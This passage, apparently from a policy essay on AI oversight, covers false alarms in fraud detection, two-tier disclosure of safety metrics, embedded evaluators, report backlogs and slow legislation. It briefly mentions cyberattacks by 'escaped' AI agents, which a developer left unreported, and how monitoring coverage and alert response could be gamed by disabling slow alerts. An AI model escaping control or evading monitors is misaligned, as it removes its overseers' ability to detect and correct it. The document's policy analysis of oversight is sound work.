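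Officials could have seen the danger before the scandal by estimating the number of false alarms. Suppose 1 per cent of a million households commit fraud, and a program flags 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 8,000 guilty households and 49,500 innocent ones, so 86 per cent of the households it flags are innocent. An official who has no figures for successful appeals cannot see this. Appeals therefore give the authority feedback and the family a remedy, provided that someone counts them and can suspend the program when too many succeed.

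A wide analysis costs more than a test of the software and requires people who understand law, administration and engineering. It also has no natural stopping point, since almost anything may affect how people use a system. Dobbe suggests setting the boundary around the conditions over which designers have some control and assigning the rest to institutions. He supports the approach in his chapter with cases and reasoning, but not with a trial of whether it reduces accidents when regulators use it. For a modest program, an agency could begin with the commands that can do serious harm, such as stopping a family's benefits, and extend the analysis only to matters connected to those commands.

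### Two tiers of disclosure

Published safety frameworks can describe which controls a developer has, but not whether they still work. Carlucci and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators require regular operational measurements. Their examples include monitoring coverage, the time from an alert to an intervention, how much code agents write compared with how much reviewers can handle, and the number and age of exceptions to security rules. These measurements would show an exception that staff approved for one week and never removed, even if the written policy stayed the same.

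Detailed figures could also help an attacker find the activities that nobody monitors. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose publishing only aggregated or redacted figures and giving the full data in confidence to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or an outside contractor.

The dispute over OpenAI's incidents showed the need for some arrangement of this kind. In a letter to Sam Altman on September 2, US congressman Greg Casar complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested, and called its response "insufficient" (Casar, 2026). A company may have good reasons not to publish logs that describe weaknesses in its own or its victims' systems. A confidential tier would remove those reasons for withholding the logs from an auditor.

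Because the full data is kept secret in the second tier, the public has to trust an auditor whose evidence it cannot see. The auditor could publish a short statement on whether the company's public figures match the full data and which activities the figures leave out. Companies would also have an incentive to improve the measured figures at the expense of unmeasured work. For example, a company could shorten its average time from alert to intervention by switching off the alerts that take longest to investigate. Auditors need access to individual cases as well as totals to detect this.

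### Evaluators inside companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company but does not answer to its managers. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting such evaluators from outside organisations, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used a similar method. It keeps resident inspectors at power plants, where they can enter the control room without waiting for a report.

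An evaluator with access to the logs could reduce the time to both detection and reporting. The evaluator could also check a company's statement that nothing happened. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breaches like OpenAI's. An outsider cannot tell whether there were none or the search missed them. An embedded evaluator could plant known examples among the transcripts and see how many the search found.

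Capture is the obvious danger, since evaluators who work alongside a company's staff may adopt their view of which problems are serious. The Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA also understood the aircraft and had daily access to its engineers, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. The main safeguard is for someone other than the company to choose and pay the evaluators and limit how long they stay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits its inspectors' time at any one plant to guard against capture.

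An evaluator also needs authority to investigate matters the company has not suggested. The scope of the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, excluded OpenAI's response to earlier warnings. A permanent evaluator with the same restriction would learn more, but only about the permitted topics. The September commitments were voluntary, so a company could narrow or withdraw the evaluator's access when the findings became inconvenient.

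### Too many reports and slow rules

More reporting can make a regulator slower. Suppose it receives $\lambda$ reports a month and can investigate $\mu$. If $\lambda$ is larger, the backlog after $t$ months is $(\lambda-\mu)t$, and a new report waits about

$$\frac{(\lambda-\mu)\,t}{\mu}$$

months. With 60 reports a month and capacity for 50, there are 120 unread reports after a year, and each new one waits about 2.4 months. A 72-hour deadline for companies achieves little if the report then joins such a queue.

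The regulator could require immediate reports of severe or novel events and regular counts of the rest, in a format that software can sort. This would be better than setting a higher reporting threshold, which would exclude the near misses that show where the next accident may come from. Someone should still read a random sample of the routine reports to check the sorting. All of this needs skilled staff. After Australia announced its plans, the chief executive of the Australian Computer Society asked where those people were in the plan.

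Legislation is also slow compared with AI development. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its main duties for high-risk systems are now due to start in December 2027. A law can last longer if it states the constraint to enforce and leaves technical thresholds to guidance that officials can revise. SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year and recommend updates. But flexible guidance makes it harder for companies to plan, and every revision gives them another chance to lobby for weaker terms.

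Companies can fill some gaps voluntarily in the meantime. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised in September to share a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents, after leaving an attack from the spring unreported. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations". A company can change a rule it wrote for itself, and the regulator may learn of the change only after an incident that the old rule would have covered.

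### Questions for judging a regime

A reader can judge any of these regimes, or a proposed one, by asking four questions about it.

To assess which variables a regulator observes, a reviewer can take each assumption behind an approval and look for a report that would show it had become false. For MCAS, the assumptions included how far it could move the stabiliser and how many sensors it needed. A regulator that counts only deaths and injuries observes the result of a false assumption but not the assumption itself.

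The delay in informing a regulator should be measured from the event, not from the company's discovery of it, until an official with authority to act has understood the report. If the law sets a deadline for only the middle of that period, something else has to shorten the rest.

A regulator that depends on one company for information should have a second source whose information the company cannot edit, such as an inspector, a victim, an employee with legal protection or a device that records crashes. The second source is useful only if its information could contradict the company's. Two reports based on the company's own logs do not meet this test.

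Regulators differ in what they can do when they learn they were wrong about a system. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit 22 days after the collision. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation but does not give the state the power to pause a model. California could therefore receive an accurate and timely report of a dangerous model and still have to rely on the developer to stop it.
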